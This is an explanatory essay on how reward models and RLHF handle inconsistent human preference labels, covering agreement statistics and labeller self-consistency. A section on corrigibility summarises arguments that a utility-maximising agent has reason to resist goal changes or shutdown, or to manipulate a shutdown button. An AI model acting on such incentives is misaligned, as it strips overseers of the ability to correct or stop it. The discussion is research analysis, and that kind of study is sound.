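# Inconsistent human preference labels and what reward models make of them

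## From human comparisons to a trained model

Developers train chat models partly on human judgements of their responses. A labeller reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one, and the record of that choice is called a preference label. Labellers disagree, the same labeller can judge the same pair differently on another day, and developers sometimes collect labels under conflicting instructions, such as "prefer the helpful answer" and "prefer the harmless answer". Developers then train one model on all of these labels.

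The standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), first trains a reward model on the labels to give each prompt-response pair a single score. The chat model then learns to produce responses that score highly. Depending on the arithmetic of each step, contradictory labels may lead to contradictory behaviour in the chat model, or they may be averaged out.

### Two poems through the pipeline

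The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) describes three stages. Developers fine-tune a language model on good example answers, fit a reward model to preference labels, and then train the language model against the reward model. In the last stage, the language model is usually called the policy.

An example from teaching shows what a label is. Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, of his course on RLHF, put one prompt to two chat models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, and asked for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. One of the poems, call it A, keeps to neat rhyming couplets and ends with an ocean growing in the fish's heart. The other, B, is looser and jokes about the fish's three-second memory. Neither is correct in the way that a sum is correct, which is why developers reach for preferences here at all. Suppose that ten labellers compare the two poems and seven pick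 A. (The seven is invented, and so are the numbers that follow from it.)

To turn these ten choices into scores, developers assume the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. Write $x$ for the prompt and $r(x,A)$ for the score of poem A. The assumption is that the chance of a labeller preferring A to B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

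Equal scores mean an even chance. A difference of 1 means a chance of about 73%, and a difference of 3 about 95%. The reward model is itself a neural network, and training adjusts its weights to make the recorded labels as probable as possible. For each label, with $y_w$ the response the labeller chose and $y_l$ the one the labeller rejected, the training loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

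The seven labels for A push the difference up, and the three labels for B pull it back down. If the model were fit to this pair alone, the loss would be lowest at a difference of $\ln(7/3)$, or about 0.85, where the predicted chance for A is exactly 70%. The difference therefore reflects how many labels went to B, but not why. Seven people who always like rhymes and three who never do will produce the same 0.85 as ten people who each choose A seven times out of ten.

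A reward model would need more information to separate those cases. It normally sees the prompt and the response (the visible context), but not who gave the label, in what mood or under what instruction (the hidden context). The instruction can matter a great deal. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) describes the two parallel collections that produced the public dataset HH-RLHF. In one, labellers asked a model for help with text tasks and chose the more helpful and honest of two responses at each turn. In the other, they tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and chose the more *harmful* response, so the response they didn't choose is the better one. The researchers mostly let the labellers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. They also noted that the two aims often conflict,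 since the safest reply to a request may be no use to the person who made it.

The last stage trains the policy. For a given prompt it assigns a probability to every possible response, and training shifts those probabilities towards responses with high scores. Left to itself this would go too far, because the reward model is an imperfect stand-in for what people want, and a policy that chases its score will find responses that exploit its mistakes. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The policy $\pi$ that training aims for is the one that maximises

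$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

averaged over prompts. The first term is the expected score. The KL divergence in the second term measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and is zero if they have not moved. The number $\beta$ sets the price of moving, so a smaller $\beta$ means stronger optimisation.

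Suppose that the starting model in the goldfish example writes only these two poems, each half the time, and that the reward model gives A 0.85 and B 0. A policy identical to the starting model has an expected score of about 0.42 and pays no penalty. A policy that always writes A scores 0.85, but its KL divergence from the starting model is $\ln 2$, about 0.69. With $\beta = 1$, its total after the penalty is about 0.15, which is worse than the unchanged policy's 0.42. With $\beta = 0.1$ and the same seven-to-three labels, the penalty shrinks to 0.07 and the total is 0.78, well above 0.42.

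Some developers skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimisation (DPO). The best policy for the objective above has a closed form, which weights each response's starting probability by the exponential of its score divided by $\beta$. Solving for the score shows that, up to a term that depends only on the prompt, $r(x,y)$ equals $\beta \log \big(\pi(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\big)$. That term cancels in the Bradley–Terry loss, which uses only the difference between two responses' scores, so substituting this expression gives a loss that fits the policy directly to the labels. In theory DPO has the same optimum as training a reward model and then optimising a policy against it. It also makes the same assumption about how labels arise, so switching to DPO does not by itself recover anything that a single score loses. In practice the two methods can give different results.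 Raheja and Pochhi point out that DPO enforces the KL constraint only at the optimum, not during training, and that it overfits more easily. They add that it needs a dataset covering the whole range of responses a policy might give, because it cannot generate new ones to learn from.

### Transitivity and coherence

If we add a third poem, C, a haiku, a labeller might prefer A to B for the rhymes, B to C for the jokes, and C to A because C is shorter. Each choice is reasonable on its own, but together they break transitivity, the property that whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. According to Raheja and Pochhi, cycles like this arise when different attributes dominate different comparisons. No scores can reproduce the cycle, because they would have to satisfy $r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A)$. If the labeller makes the three choices equally often and with equal consistency, the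 best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three poems the same score, so it predicts even odds for every pair even though the labeller has a definite preference in each.

Transitivity is one condition of a theorem that von Neumann and Morgenstern published in 1947. If someone's preferences are complete, transitive, continuous and independent of irrelevant mixtures, one utility function can represent them, and choosing rationally amounts to maximising its expected value. Lambert argues that this result is used in RLHF to justify fitting a single score, although essentially none of the conditions hold for preference labels, because people's preferences drift, depend on framing, and have many dimensions. This argument concerns the inputs to training and leaves open whether the trained policy is any more consistent than the people who labelled for it.

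A policy has a coherent objective if a single ranking of outcomes explains its choices across contexts, even when those choices differ. Suppose a policy writes poem A when a primary-school teacher asks for a goldfish poem and poem B when the editor of a comic magazine does. One objective, "write what this reader will enjoy", explains both choices, and a reward model can express it because the prompt is one of its inputs. If the policy instead chose between the poems according to whether the user had typed in capital letters, only a very odd ranking would explain its choices. If outcomes may include every detail of the context, some ranking will always explain a policy's choices, so calling the policy coherent is informative only if someone has first defined what counts as an outcome.

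### Corrigibility and its connection with coherence

Much of the interest in whether models have coherent objectives comes from concern about whether people can correct them. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) introduced the term for an agent's willingness to tolerate or assist outside correction. A corrigible agent lets its programmers alter it or switch it off and does not deceive them. It also tends to repair broken safety measures, or at least report them, and it stays correctable as it builds new systems. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where most of the authors worked, announced the paper in *New paper* (2014) as describing a new problem area.

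Their argument starts from an agent that maximises the expected value of some utility function $U$. The agent will usually achieve more $U$ if it goes on maximising $U$, so it has a reason to prevent anyone from changing its goal. This holds even if the agent knows that its programmers meant to install another function, $U^*$, because it judges the change by how much $U$ would result. Shutdown is the clearest case, since an agent that is off achieves nothing.

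Soares and colleagues proved that the obvious remedy of giving the agent two goals, one for normal running and one for shutting down once somebody presses a button, fails if the goals are badly balanced. Suppose the agent gets 10 points for running normally and 2 for obeying the button, and the programmers are as likely to press it as not. If the agent leaves them alone, it gets 6 points on average. If it can stop them from pressing by giving up 1 point, it gets 9. If shutting down earns 20 points instead, the agent does better by provoking them into pressing.

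Adding a correcting term can make the two cases always equally valuable in expectation, so that the agent has no incentive to influence the button. But the agent also has no incentive to make sure that the machines it builds obey the button. It can even benefit from what the paper calls managing the news. In the paper's example, a coin toss is worth 10 to the agent on heads and nothing on tails. Watching the toss is worth 5, but building an arm that presses the button on tails is worth 10, because the correcting term credits the agent for being shut down as if it would otherwise have won. The authors concluded that a solution might mean giving up utility maximisation altogether, and said they did not know what could replace it.

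If a model is trained towards two goals in different contexts and plans across the switch between them, it is a single agent whose objective has two parts. It therefore has a reason to steer towards whichever part yields more reward.

Shard theory disputes that trained systems are like this. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) summarises the original post by Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, who proposed that human values are "shards", influences on decisions that are built up by reinforcement and activated by context. For instance, a friend's smile is rewarding, so it strengthens the thoughts that led to the meeting, and similar thoughts then come more readily in similar situations. *Shard Theory*, an overview of the research programme, applies the same account to artificial reinforcement learners.

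Pope explicitly contrasted people with utility maximisers in an interview on the podcast AXRP (2023). He said that people hide biscuits from themselves, which is pointless for an agent with one fixed trade-off between biscuits and fitness but makes sense if seeing a biscuit activates a tendency that the rest of the person would rather not activate. He expected the behaviour of most deep learning systems to stay dependent on context in this way, and thought that language models arguably have broader values than people do, because they can act on almost any values depending on the prompt. His clearest machine example is an agent that learned to run through mazes with cheese always in the top right corner. When experimenters moved the cheese, the agent still headed for the corner. Turner's group later found that the agent had two tendencies, one to go to cheese if there is some nearby and one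 to go to the top right otherwise.

The interviewer, Daniel Filan, raised the natural objection that tendencies that can influence one another might bargain until the whole behaves much like a utility maximiser. Pope had once believed this, but by 2023 he thought the bargaining would take too much computation, since it would require predicting every context the tendencies might meet and weighing each one correctly. His reasoning concerns the ideal end point, and a system could fall well short of that and still be coherent enough to protect its goals in the situations that matter. The maze agent is also a very small system to generalise from. A bundle of tendencies would not necessarily be safe just because one argument for danger does not apply to it, and Pope himself said that shard theory cannot rule out evil, since some humans are evil.

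### What training could do with labels that conflict

Soares and colleagues reasoned about utility maximisers in general, and Pope about reinforcement in general, so neither side's argument depends on inconsistent preference labels. A further hypothesis is that conflicting labels push a model towards what one side or the other describes, and it can take two forms.

One possibility is that training transmits the inconsistency. If labels conflict because labellers apply different standards to different kinds of request, and the prompt shows the kind of request, the reward model can learn each standard where it applies and the policy can learn a different objective for each context. The other possibility is that training averages the conflicting labels and then sharpens the result. If the cause of the conflict is hidden, the reward model has to use one score for everybody, a compromise that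 under some conditions amounts to a Borda count of the labellers' votes. The policy is then optimised for this score, and if $\beta$ is small, a policy trained on seven votes to three for the rhyming goldfish will write the rhyming goldfish almost every time.

Both can be true, at different stages of training. A reward model might keep one standard for the schoolteacher's prompts and another for the magazine editor's, while averaging over the labellers who disagreed within each group. Policy training might then exaggerate both averages. The resulting model would have several objectives, each more one-sided than the preferences of the labellers it came from.

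## How often labellers disagree with one another

Published studies find that two people comparing the same two responses make the same choice roughly 63% to 80% of the time, a rate researchers call inter-rater agreement. If both people chose at random, they would agree 50% of the time. The studies differ in their labellers, their responses and the answers they allowed, all of which affect the rate.

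### Agreement rates and how researchers collected them

Agreement is at the low end in HH-RLHF. Bai and colleagues selected labellers for their writing, not for agreement. From the 20 or so most prolific crowdworkers, who had produced about 80% of the data, they kept those who wrote sophisticated and varied dialogues, guessing that good writers would also be good judges. They also discarded every comparison in which the labeller had reported the weakest available preference. When Anthropic's researchers later labelled about 320 of the test comparisons, they agreed with the crowdworkers about 63% of the time. They called this poor, but suspected that the sample was unrepresentative, because their reward model was several percentage points less accurate on it than on the full test set.

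OpenAI did screen its labellers for InstructGPT, its 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT. It tested applicants partly on how often they ranked responses as its researchers did, with a soft cut-off of 75%, and hired about 40 contractors. They agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, give or take 1.5 points. Members of a second group, who took no screening test and supplied no training labels, agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, so screening probably doesn't explain why OpenAI's figure is higher than Anthropic's. Anthropic also measured agreement between crowdworkers and researchers, whereas OpenAI measured agreement among contractors.

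Newer datasets have similar rates. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts from a pool of 16 judged each of 5,651 pairs of long research reports written by AI systems. Any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of the pairs. *TaP* (2025) reports that people agreed with one another nearly 80% of the time on a sample of 300 prompts, and that language models labelling the same sample agreed more than 90% of the time. Models trained on similar text can share biases, so their higher agreement does not necessarily mean they were better judges.

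How often labellers disagree also depends on which answers they can give. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024) let labellers say that two responses were equally good. An in-house group with several rounds of training and an outside group from the general public judged the same 209 pairs, on subjects such as general knowledge, logic and mathematics. The groups gave the same answer on 70% of the pairs and opposite answers on only 4.5%, or nine or ten pairs. On the remaining quarter, one group saw a difference and the other did not. When the researchers counted only "better" and "worse" judgements, 77% matched and 6.5% were opposite. These figures don't add up to 100%, so the count presumably still includes pairs that one of the groups called even. If both groups had been forced to choose, they would have contradicted each other on some of the pairs that one group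 called even.

### Agreement beyond chance

Some agreement is luck. Researchers correct for this with a statistic called kappa, which compares the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ that chance alone would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. If each labeller picks the first response half the time, two labellers would by chance both pick the first on a quarter of the pairs and both pick the second on another quarter, so $p_e$ is 0.5. For the 63% agreement in HH-RLHF, kappa is then $(0.63 - 0.5)/0.5 = 0.26$, about a quarter of the way from chance to perfect agreement. The experts' 71.4% agreement on research reports gives a kappa of 0.43.

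Kappa can mislead when nearly all the labels are the same. In one check in *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark of when a chat model should use what it remembers about a user, two labellers agreed on 97.75% of the items. Both gave the most common answer so often that chance alone would have produced 97.77% agreement, so kappa was −0.010. On another question in the same study, agreement of 99.25% gave a kappa of 0.985. *SpecEval* (2025) also reports low kappas, because most of the model responses its labellers checked complied with the rules. This is less of a problem when labellers compare two responses, because developers can shuffle the order of the responses to keep the labels balanced.

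Some datasets also record how strong each preference is. Their creators usually report a weighted kappa, which penalises a disagreement more heavily the further apart the two answers are, so the values are not strictly comparable with 0.26. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analysed the individual labels from two such datasets. MultiPref has 10,000 pairs with four labels each, and its weighted kappa is 0.268. HelpSteer2 has 12,000 pairs, and three to five labellers scored each response separately from 1 to 5. Taking the difference between the two responses' scores as the preference gives a weighted kappa of 0.389.

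The researchers counted a pair of responses as diverging if labellers disagreed about which was better and at least one labeller had more than a slight preference. About 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 met this definition.

*Reward Lightning* (2026) reports a much higher kappa, 0.68, on 1,000 pairs of generated videos. Its labellers first went through repeated rounds of calibration until their agreement stopped changing. Calibration teaches everyone the same standard, so 0.68 mostly reflects how well people can apply that standard and is weak evidence of how similar their own tastes are.

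### Error, division and indifference

What does 63% agreement tell us about the labellers? Suppose that one response in every pair really is better, and that each labeller independently finds it with probability $q$. Two labellers agree if both find it or both miss it, which happens with probability

$$q^2 + (1-q)^2$$

Setting this to 0.63 gives a $q$ of about 0.755. On this account, all labellers have the same preferences, and each labels about one pair in four wrongly.

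Now suppose that nobody makes mistakes, but on every pair 24.5% of people firmly prefer the other response. Two people drawn at random again agree with probability $0.755^2 + 0.245^2 \approx 0.63$. As with the seven-to-three vote on the goldfish poems, we cannot tell the cause from the split, even with a thousand labels, because they would divide about 755 to 245 in either case.

Indifference could also produce 63% agreement. If labellers always agreed when there was a real difference and chose at random when there wasn't, only 26% of pairs would contain a real difference, since $0.26 + 0.74 \times 0.5 = 0.63$. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that people give some labels without having any underlying preference.

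Differing preferences and labelling errors can also combine to produce agreement of about 63%, for example if 18% of people prefer the other response and everyone mislabels one comparison in ten. The calculation is sensitive to the assumption that both labellers are equally reliable. If Anthropic's researchers found the better response 90% of the time, the crowdworkers would only have to find it about 66% of the time to produce the published figure.

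These cases call for different training. If the disagreement is error, the majority label is more trustworthy than any one labeller, and averaging is appropriate. If it reflects a real division in preferences, averaging overrules a quarter of the population on every pair. The standard method assumes that disagreement is error. According to the statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the usual model implies that all labellers share one underlying preference, and a common extension gives each labeller a separate "rationality" parameter. This extension allows some labellers to be more careless than others but still assumes that they all want the same thing.

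### What labellers disagree about

To find out why labellers disagree, Zhang and colleagues read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and drew up a list of ten causes. Three of the researchers then assigned causes to 50 new pairs from each dataset. The table gives the share of diverging pairs with each cause. The columns add up to more than 100% because a pair can have several causes.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
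|---|---|---|
| Prompt open to more than one reading | 20% | 22% |
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Taste, mainly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on grounds of safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
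| Factual errors and broken output | 14% | 24% |

In many of these disagreements, someone could reasonably prefer either response. When asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, one model wrote 356 words about style and personal preference and another wrote 53. When asked to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server (a database program), one model described itself as robust and scalable, while the other started behaving like a database prompt.

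The researchers concluded that most disagreement comes from individual taste rather than mistakes. I think the table shows only that strong disagreements usually have an intelligible reason, not what share of all disagreement is taste. The researchers inferred the causes from the texts without asking the labellers, and almost any two responses differ in length, so length is nearly always available as an explanation. Their own agreement about the causes was moderate, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58. They had also already removed the pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference, where arbitrary choices are most likely. The best evidence of real division is that labellers significantly preferred opposite responses in 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, which is hard to explain as random choice between nearly equal responses.

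They then tested whether reward models score contested pairs differently from agreed ones. They trained Bradley–Terry models on each dataset, starting from Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and tested them on 500 unseen examples. On MultiPref pairs where labellers agreed, a model trained on majority labels gave the response it scored higher an average 79% chance of winning. Score differences were similar on contested pairs. Training on every individual label lowered the average on agreed pairs to 67%, but the model's scores still did not separate contested pairs from agreed ones.

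One way to measure whether a reward model's scores reflect disagreement is to repeatedly pick a contested pair and an agreed pair at random and count how often the contested one has the smaller score difference. Guessing would give 50%, and the Bradley–Terry models scored between 44% and 49%. This is surprising because a reward model fit to one pair alone would give a seven-to-three split a smaller difference than a unanimous vote. On unseen pairs the model can use only the text, and differences in the text that people disagree about seem to change its score as much as those they agree about. Models that the researchers trained to predict the spread of opinion as well as the average did better, at 58% to 65%. So the text contains some information about which pairs will divide people, and the Bradley–Terry models did not use it.

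### Pairs in which both responses are acceptable

In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked participants to mark each response as acceptable or not, instead of comparing responses. They gave 20 Malaysian participants prompts based on local online discussions, each with three responses from different language models. Three participants judged every prompt. The researchers used the date of Malaysia's independence to illustrate why two answers might both be acceptable. It is 1957 for someone thinking of the Federation of Malaya, and 1963 for someone thinking of the larger country that included Sabah and Sarawak.

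On 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), at least two responses were each accepted by a majority of the judges. That is about what chance would produce. Participants accepted about 65% of all responses, and if each of them had accepted responses at random at that rate, around 80% of prompts would have had two or more majority-accepted responses. The result therefore shows that people readily accept responses, but it is not evidence that they agree on which ones to accept.

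A labeller who finds both responses acceptable will pick one if required to, and the record will look the same as if they had a firm preference. Chua and colleagues argue that forced choice can artificially create the convergence that RLHF assumes. In their data, a majority accepted the response in the third position on 73 prompts, but it would have been the single winner on only 14. Ties exaggerate this difference, because on 44 prompts no response came first outright and the method still had to name a winner.

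The sample is small, and the researchers deliberately chose value-laden prompts, so 79% is not an estimate for ordinary chat. But on a quarter of pairs, one of Yan's groups saw a difference and the other did not. Together, these results suggest that indifference could plausibly explain a good part of the disagreement in forced comparisons.

### The case that most disagreement is error

Many developers treat disagreement as noise to remove. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, collected new preference labels for HelpSteer2 on a scale that did not allow ties. The weighted kappa of the raw labels was 0.489. They kept the three most similar labels for each pair and dropped the 10% of pairs on which those three were still far apart, which raised kappa to 0.843. Dropping the 22% of pairs with an average preference near zero raised it to 0.878.

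Discarding the outlying labels raises kappa whether or not they were mistakes, because keeping the three most similar of five labels turns a three-to-two split into a unanimous vote. The performance of the resulting models is better evidence that they were. A reward model trained on the filtered data ranked first on RewardBench, a benchmark of pairs with a known better response, in October 2024. Wang and colleagues also report that Llama-3-70B reward models trained on HH-RLHF scored at most 60% on the benchmark's hard chat questions, while the same model trained on HelpSteer2 scored above 80%. They cite earlier work that blamed noisy labels for a similar failure.

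This is probably the strongest argument for the error view, since only the training data changes, not the base model or the test. But the prompts and responses change along with the labels. A benchmark with one correct answer per question also can't reward a model for representing a divided public.

Other evidence also suggests that labellers make mistakes. Bai and colleagues noticed that their crowdworkers often preferred responses with broken web links, a mistake they could have caught by checking the links. Yan and colleagues had GPT-4 judge 85 pairs, chosen mainly because their two groups of labellers had disagreed on them. It agreed with the trained group on 64% and with the outsiders on 44%. For questions about logic and mathematics, this suggests that the outsiders were more often wrong, although GPT-4's preferences may simply resemble the trained group's.

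Bai and colleagues also found that their largest reward model agreed with Anthropic's researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did. Errors cancelling out in the average could explain this, but so could people having different preferences. If 75.5% of people prefer one response, a model that always predicts the popular choice will match a random person 75.5% of the time, while two random people will match only 63% of the time. The finding counts a little against pure indifference, because if people disagreed only when they were choosing at random, no model could predict those choices or beat 63%.

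*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* treats the experts' 71.4% agreement as a practical upper bound for any model trained on their labels. By the same arithmetic, this is correct only if all the disagreement comes from pairs on which the experts choose at random. If they instead make errors or are divided at the same rate on every pair, the bound is about 83%.

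The experts' agreement also varied by subject, from a kappa of 0.503 for law and regulation to 0.348 for the arts. With balanced labels, these correspond to about 75% and 67% agreement. Taste presumably explains some of the gap, but the experts still disagreed on about one pair in four about law, where more of the content can be checked. I think that error causes much of the disagreement on factual questions, especially among untrained labellers, and that nobody has shown it causes most of the disagreement on open-ended ones.

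### What label statistics can and cannot show

Agreement rates measure agreement only on the responses that labellers saw. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between responses to everyday prompts, and the researchers had curated most of the responses to express different values, such as traditional or secular ones. Opinions varied widely within every country. But when the researchers sampled four responses at a time from each of 21 language models, 60% to 80% of the sets contained no response expressing traditional values, or none expressing "survival" values, which emphasise economic and physical security.

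A grieving user may want a reply that mentions their faith. If all the responses are secular, that preference won't appear in the labels, and the user may choose between near-identical replies more or less at random. Ordinary data collection can therefore hide real differences in what people want and also add noise, so the agreement rate doesn't show whether people want the same thing.

Knowing who gave each label would help separate differences in taste from error or indifference. If the same people dissent by preferring the shorter response on pair after pair, their dissent reflects taste. If each person's dissents follow no pattern, they look more like error or indifference. Checking this takes many labels per person and many people per pair, and most public datasets have too few of one or the other. The dataset that accompanies the five-country survey is an exception, with 233,319 comparisons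 and at least ten labellers on more than 2,500 of its prompts. A more direct test is to ask the same person the same question again, since people should repeat a firm preference more reliably than an arbitrary choice.

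## How wording, order and occasion change one person's answer

Asking labellers to judge the same pair again would rule out some explanations for the 63% agreement in HH-RLHF. Labellers with firm but different tastes should repeat their earlier choices nearly every time. If they disagree because of error or indifference, they will repeat them only about 63% of the time, because their second judgment is as error-prone or arbitrary as another person's. High self-consistency would therefore point to real differences in taste, while low self-consistency would leave both error and indifference as possible explanations.

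Few datasets can be used to test whether a labeller answers consistently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that in the most widely used ones, a labeller rarely scores the same response twice. They test the thesis in their subtitle, *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, using sixty years of research into how people answer questions and two datasets that happen to contain repeated or near-repeated items.

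### Preferences that people build when asked

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse published a study of people who had answered the same political questions months apart. On several issues their earlier and later answers were only weakly correlated, which suggested that many respondents had no opinion and answered anyway. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. They have since attributed them to a wish to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and have found that the distribution of answers changes sharply when a survey offers "I don't know". Developers who make labellers choose between two responses do not give them that option.

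People can also have real reasons for an answer without having a settled preference. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showed in 1971 that someone may choose A over B and still give B the higher number when asked to rate them. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1981 that wording alone can change a choice. For example, people respond differently to a 90% survival rate and a 10% mortality rate, though both describe the same treatment. Slovic concluded in 1995 that people often have no complete ranking of their options and construct a preference on the spot from whatever considerations seem relevant. A labeller might pick goldfish poem B one day because they are in the mood for a joke, and poem A the next day for its rhymes.

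A constructed preference can still be worth learning. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of a labeller who chooses A over B in 75% of contexts, and accept that training on this as a weak preference is defensible. The Bradley–Terry model would turn it into a score difference of $\ln 3$, about 1.1. With a non-attitude, there is no preference to learn. If labellers with no opinion pick at random, many such labels will average out to a difference of zero, so they weaken the reward model's scores without biasing them. The damage is greater if these labellers all respond to the same irrelevant cue, such as a word in the prompt or a response's place on the screen, because averaging doesn't remove a bias they share.

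It is unclear how far these findings apply to chat models. Ghafouri and colleagues concede that comparing two concrete responses can be easier than answering an abstract political question, and that labellers probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better. They expect inconsistency mainly in value judgements, such as whether a response is harmful or politically neutral.

### Scoring the same thing twice

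The two datasets they used, PRISM and PluriHarms, contain ratings rather than comparisons. PRISM participants scored chat models' responses on a 100-point scale, and PluriHarms participants scored how harmful a prompt was from 0 to 100. The researchers looked for pairs of similar items scored by the same person, and called a pair inconsistent if the two scores were at least 15 points apart. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent, and in PluriHarms, 240 of 673 (35.7%) were.

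The median PRISM labeller was inconsistent on 56.4% of pairs, far above the overall rate of 19.9%. A few labellers with many consistent pairs could in principle cause such a gap, but the mean difference between scores, 23.7 points, suggests another reason. If 80% of the pairs were less than 15 points apart, the other 20% would have to average nearly 60 points apart to bring the mean that high, but the inconsistent pairs that the researchers examined most closely averaged 35. The median labeller's rate and the mean difference probably come from a wider pool in the paper's appendix, which has 43,933 PRISM pairs with similar prompts, 54.9% of them inconsistent.

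That wider pool may well include different responses to the same prompt, and a labeller who scores them differently is not being inconsistent. The 19.9% is therefore the safer figure, though it has the same problem. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 also had identical responses.

The PluriHarms figure needs a similar correction. Its 673 observations come from only seven pairs of prompts, each scored by up to 100 people, and in four of those pairs the researchers considered one prompt more harmful than the other. In one such pair, the first prompt asked how a school records pupils' grades and the second asked what personal details the school keeps. About half of the labellers scored the second prompt more than 15 points higher, as the researchers thought they should. The four pairs produced about 106 such cases, and the 15-point rule counts all of them among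 the 240 inconsistencies.

The cleanest cases are 44 pairs of ratings in PRISM in which one person scored the same response by the same model to the same prompt twice, 15 to 90 points apart. The researchers classified each pair by its likely cause.

- They called 25 of them (57%) non-attitudes, because they could see no basis for a preference. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.
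- They called 14 (32%) constructed preferences, because the response could reasonably seem good or bad. A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model got 87 and 54 from the same person, who may have found it balanced once and evasive the other time.
- They put 4 (9%) down to confusion about the task. In one, the model had merely repeated the prompt, and the labeller gave it 47 and 1.
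- They thought that one (2%) showed a real but unsettled view, about whether a chat model should agree with a political statement.

The researchers classified all 18 inconsistencies on greetings and other generic exchanges as non-attitudes, and none of the 18 on subjective, value-laden or task-based content. They take this as a sign that their categories are meaningful, but it is weak evidence because they used the type of content to decide the category. The 44 cases also don't show how often people score identical responses inconsistently, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent and did not report how many identical repeats got similar scores. The conversation around a repeated response may also have differed, and a greeting that is fine as an opening could deserve a low score halfway through a discussion.

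### Saying the same thing in different words

In the other three PluriHarms pairs, the researchers judged the two prompts equivalent. The pairs were about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, how to reverse-engineer an app to find its weaknesses, and how to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls. In 16.7% of the 281 observations, the same person's two scores were more than 30 points apart. One labeller scored one reactor prompt at 100 and the other at 0.

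| Subject of the two prompts | Average score, first wording | Average score, second wording | Labellers whose scores differed by more than 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Reverse-engineering an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding reactor controls | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

Ghafouri and colleagues attribute these gaps to the wording. But nobody in PluriHarms scored an identical prompt twice, so we don't know how much the scores would have changed without any rewording. Averaging across 90 or so people largely cancels out random changes, but not the effect of a word that alarms most readers. On the app prompts, more than a fifth of labellers changed their score by over 30 points, some up and some down, but the average moved by only 1.1. Unsteady answers alone could produce that pattern. Only the reactor prompts show a clear effect of wording on the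 group, with a difference of 14.9 points.

Even this pair may differ in more than wording. One reactor prompt asks for a rapid increase in reactivity while "ignoring alarms", and the other asks for maximum power while suppressing automatic shutdown. A single researcher judged them equivalent, and a labeller who knows about reactors might disagree. The team's follow-up survey had only 15 participants and two pairs of prompts, and found a significant effect of wording for one pair.

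If prompt wording does shift a whole group's judgements, the reward model can learn the shift, because the prompt is part of its input. It might then score responses differently for two versions of the same request. But a labeller's changes of mind from one day to the next are hidden context, meaning that the model's input doesn't include them.

### Whether inconsistent labellers push the verdict one way

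Ghafouri and colleagues claim that inconsistency also biases the overall verdict. They grouped the PluriHarms prompts into themes such as self-harm and privacy, and measured how much each labeller's scores varied within a theme compared with random sets of prompts scored by the same person:

$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of the labeller's scores within the theme}}{\text{average variance over random sets of the same size}}$$

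A value near 1 means the labeller's scores vary as much within a theme as across unrelated prompts. Most labellers had values below 1. The more consistent half rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the rest, and the correlation between inconsistency and average harm score was −0.65. The researchers report that filtering out inconsistent labellers reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

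The 18.6% is hard to interpret. The paper's appendix describes a simulation that drew five labellers at a time. The verdict changed on 17 prompts when all five came from the more consistent half, and on 11 when all five came from the less consistent half. The researchers don't explain how these counts relate to the 18.6%. The filter was also severe, since it removed half of the labellers.

A deeper problem with the measure is that prompts on the same theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are. A careful labeller who scores a harmless privacy question at 5 and a dangerous one at 95 will have a high variance within the theme, while someone who scores everything about privacy at 90 will have a low variance and a high average. This could produce much of the correlation even if every labeller were perfectly self-consistent. Filtering on this measure may therefore favour people who judge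 by topic over people who judge each prompt on its merits. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

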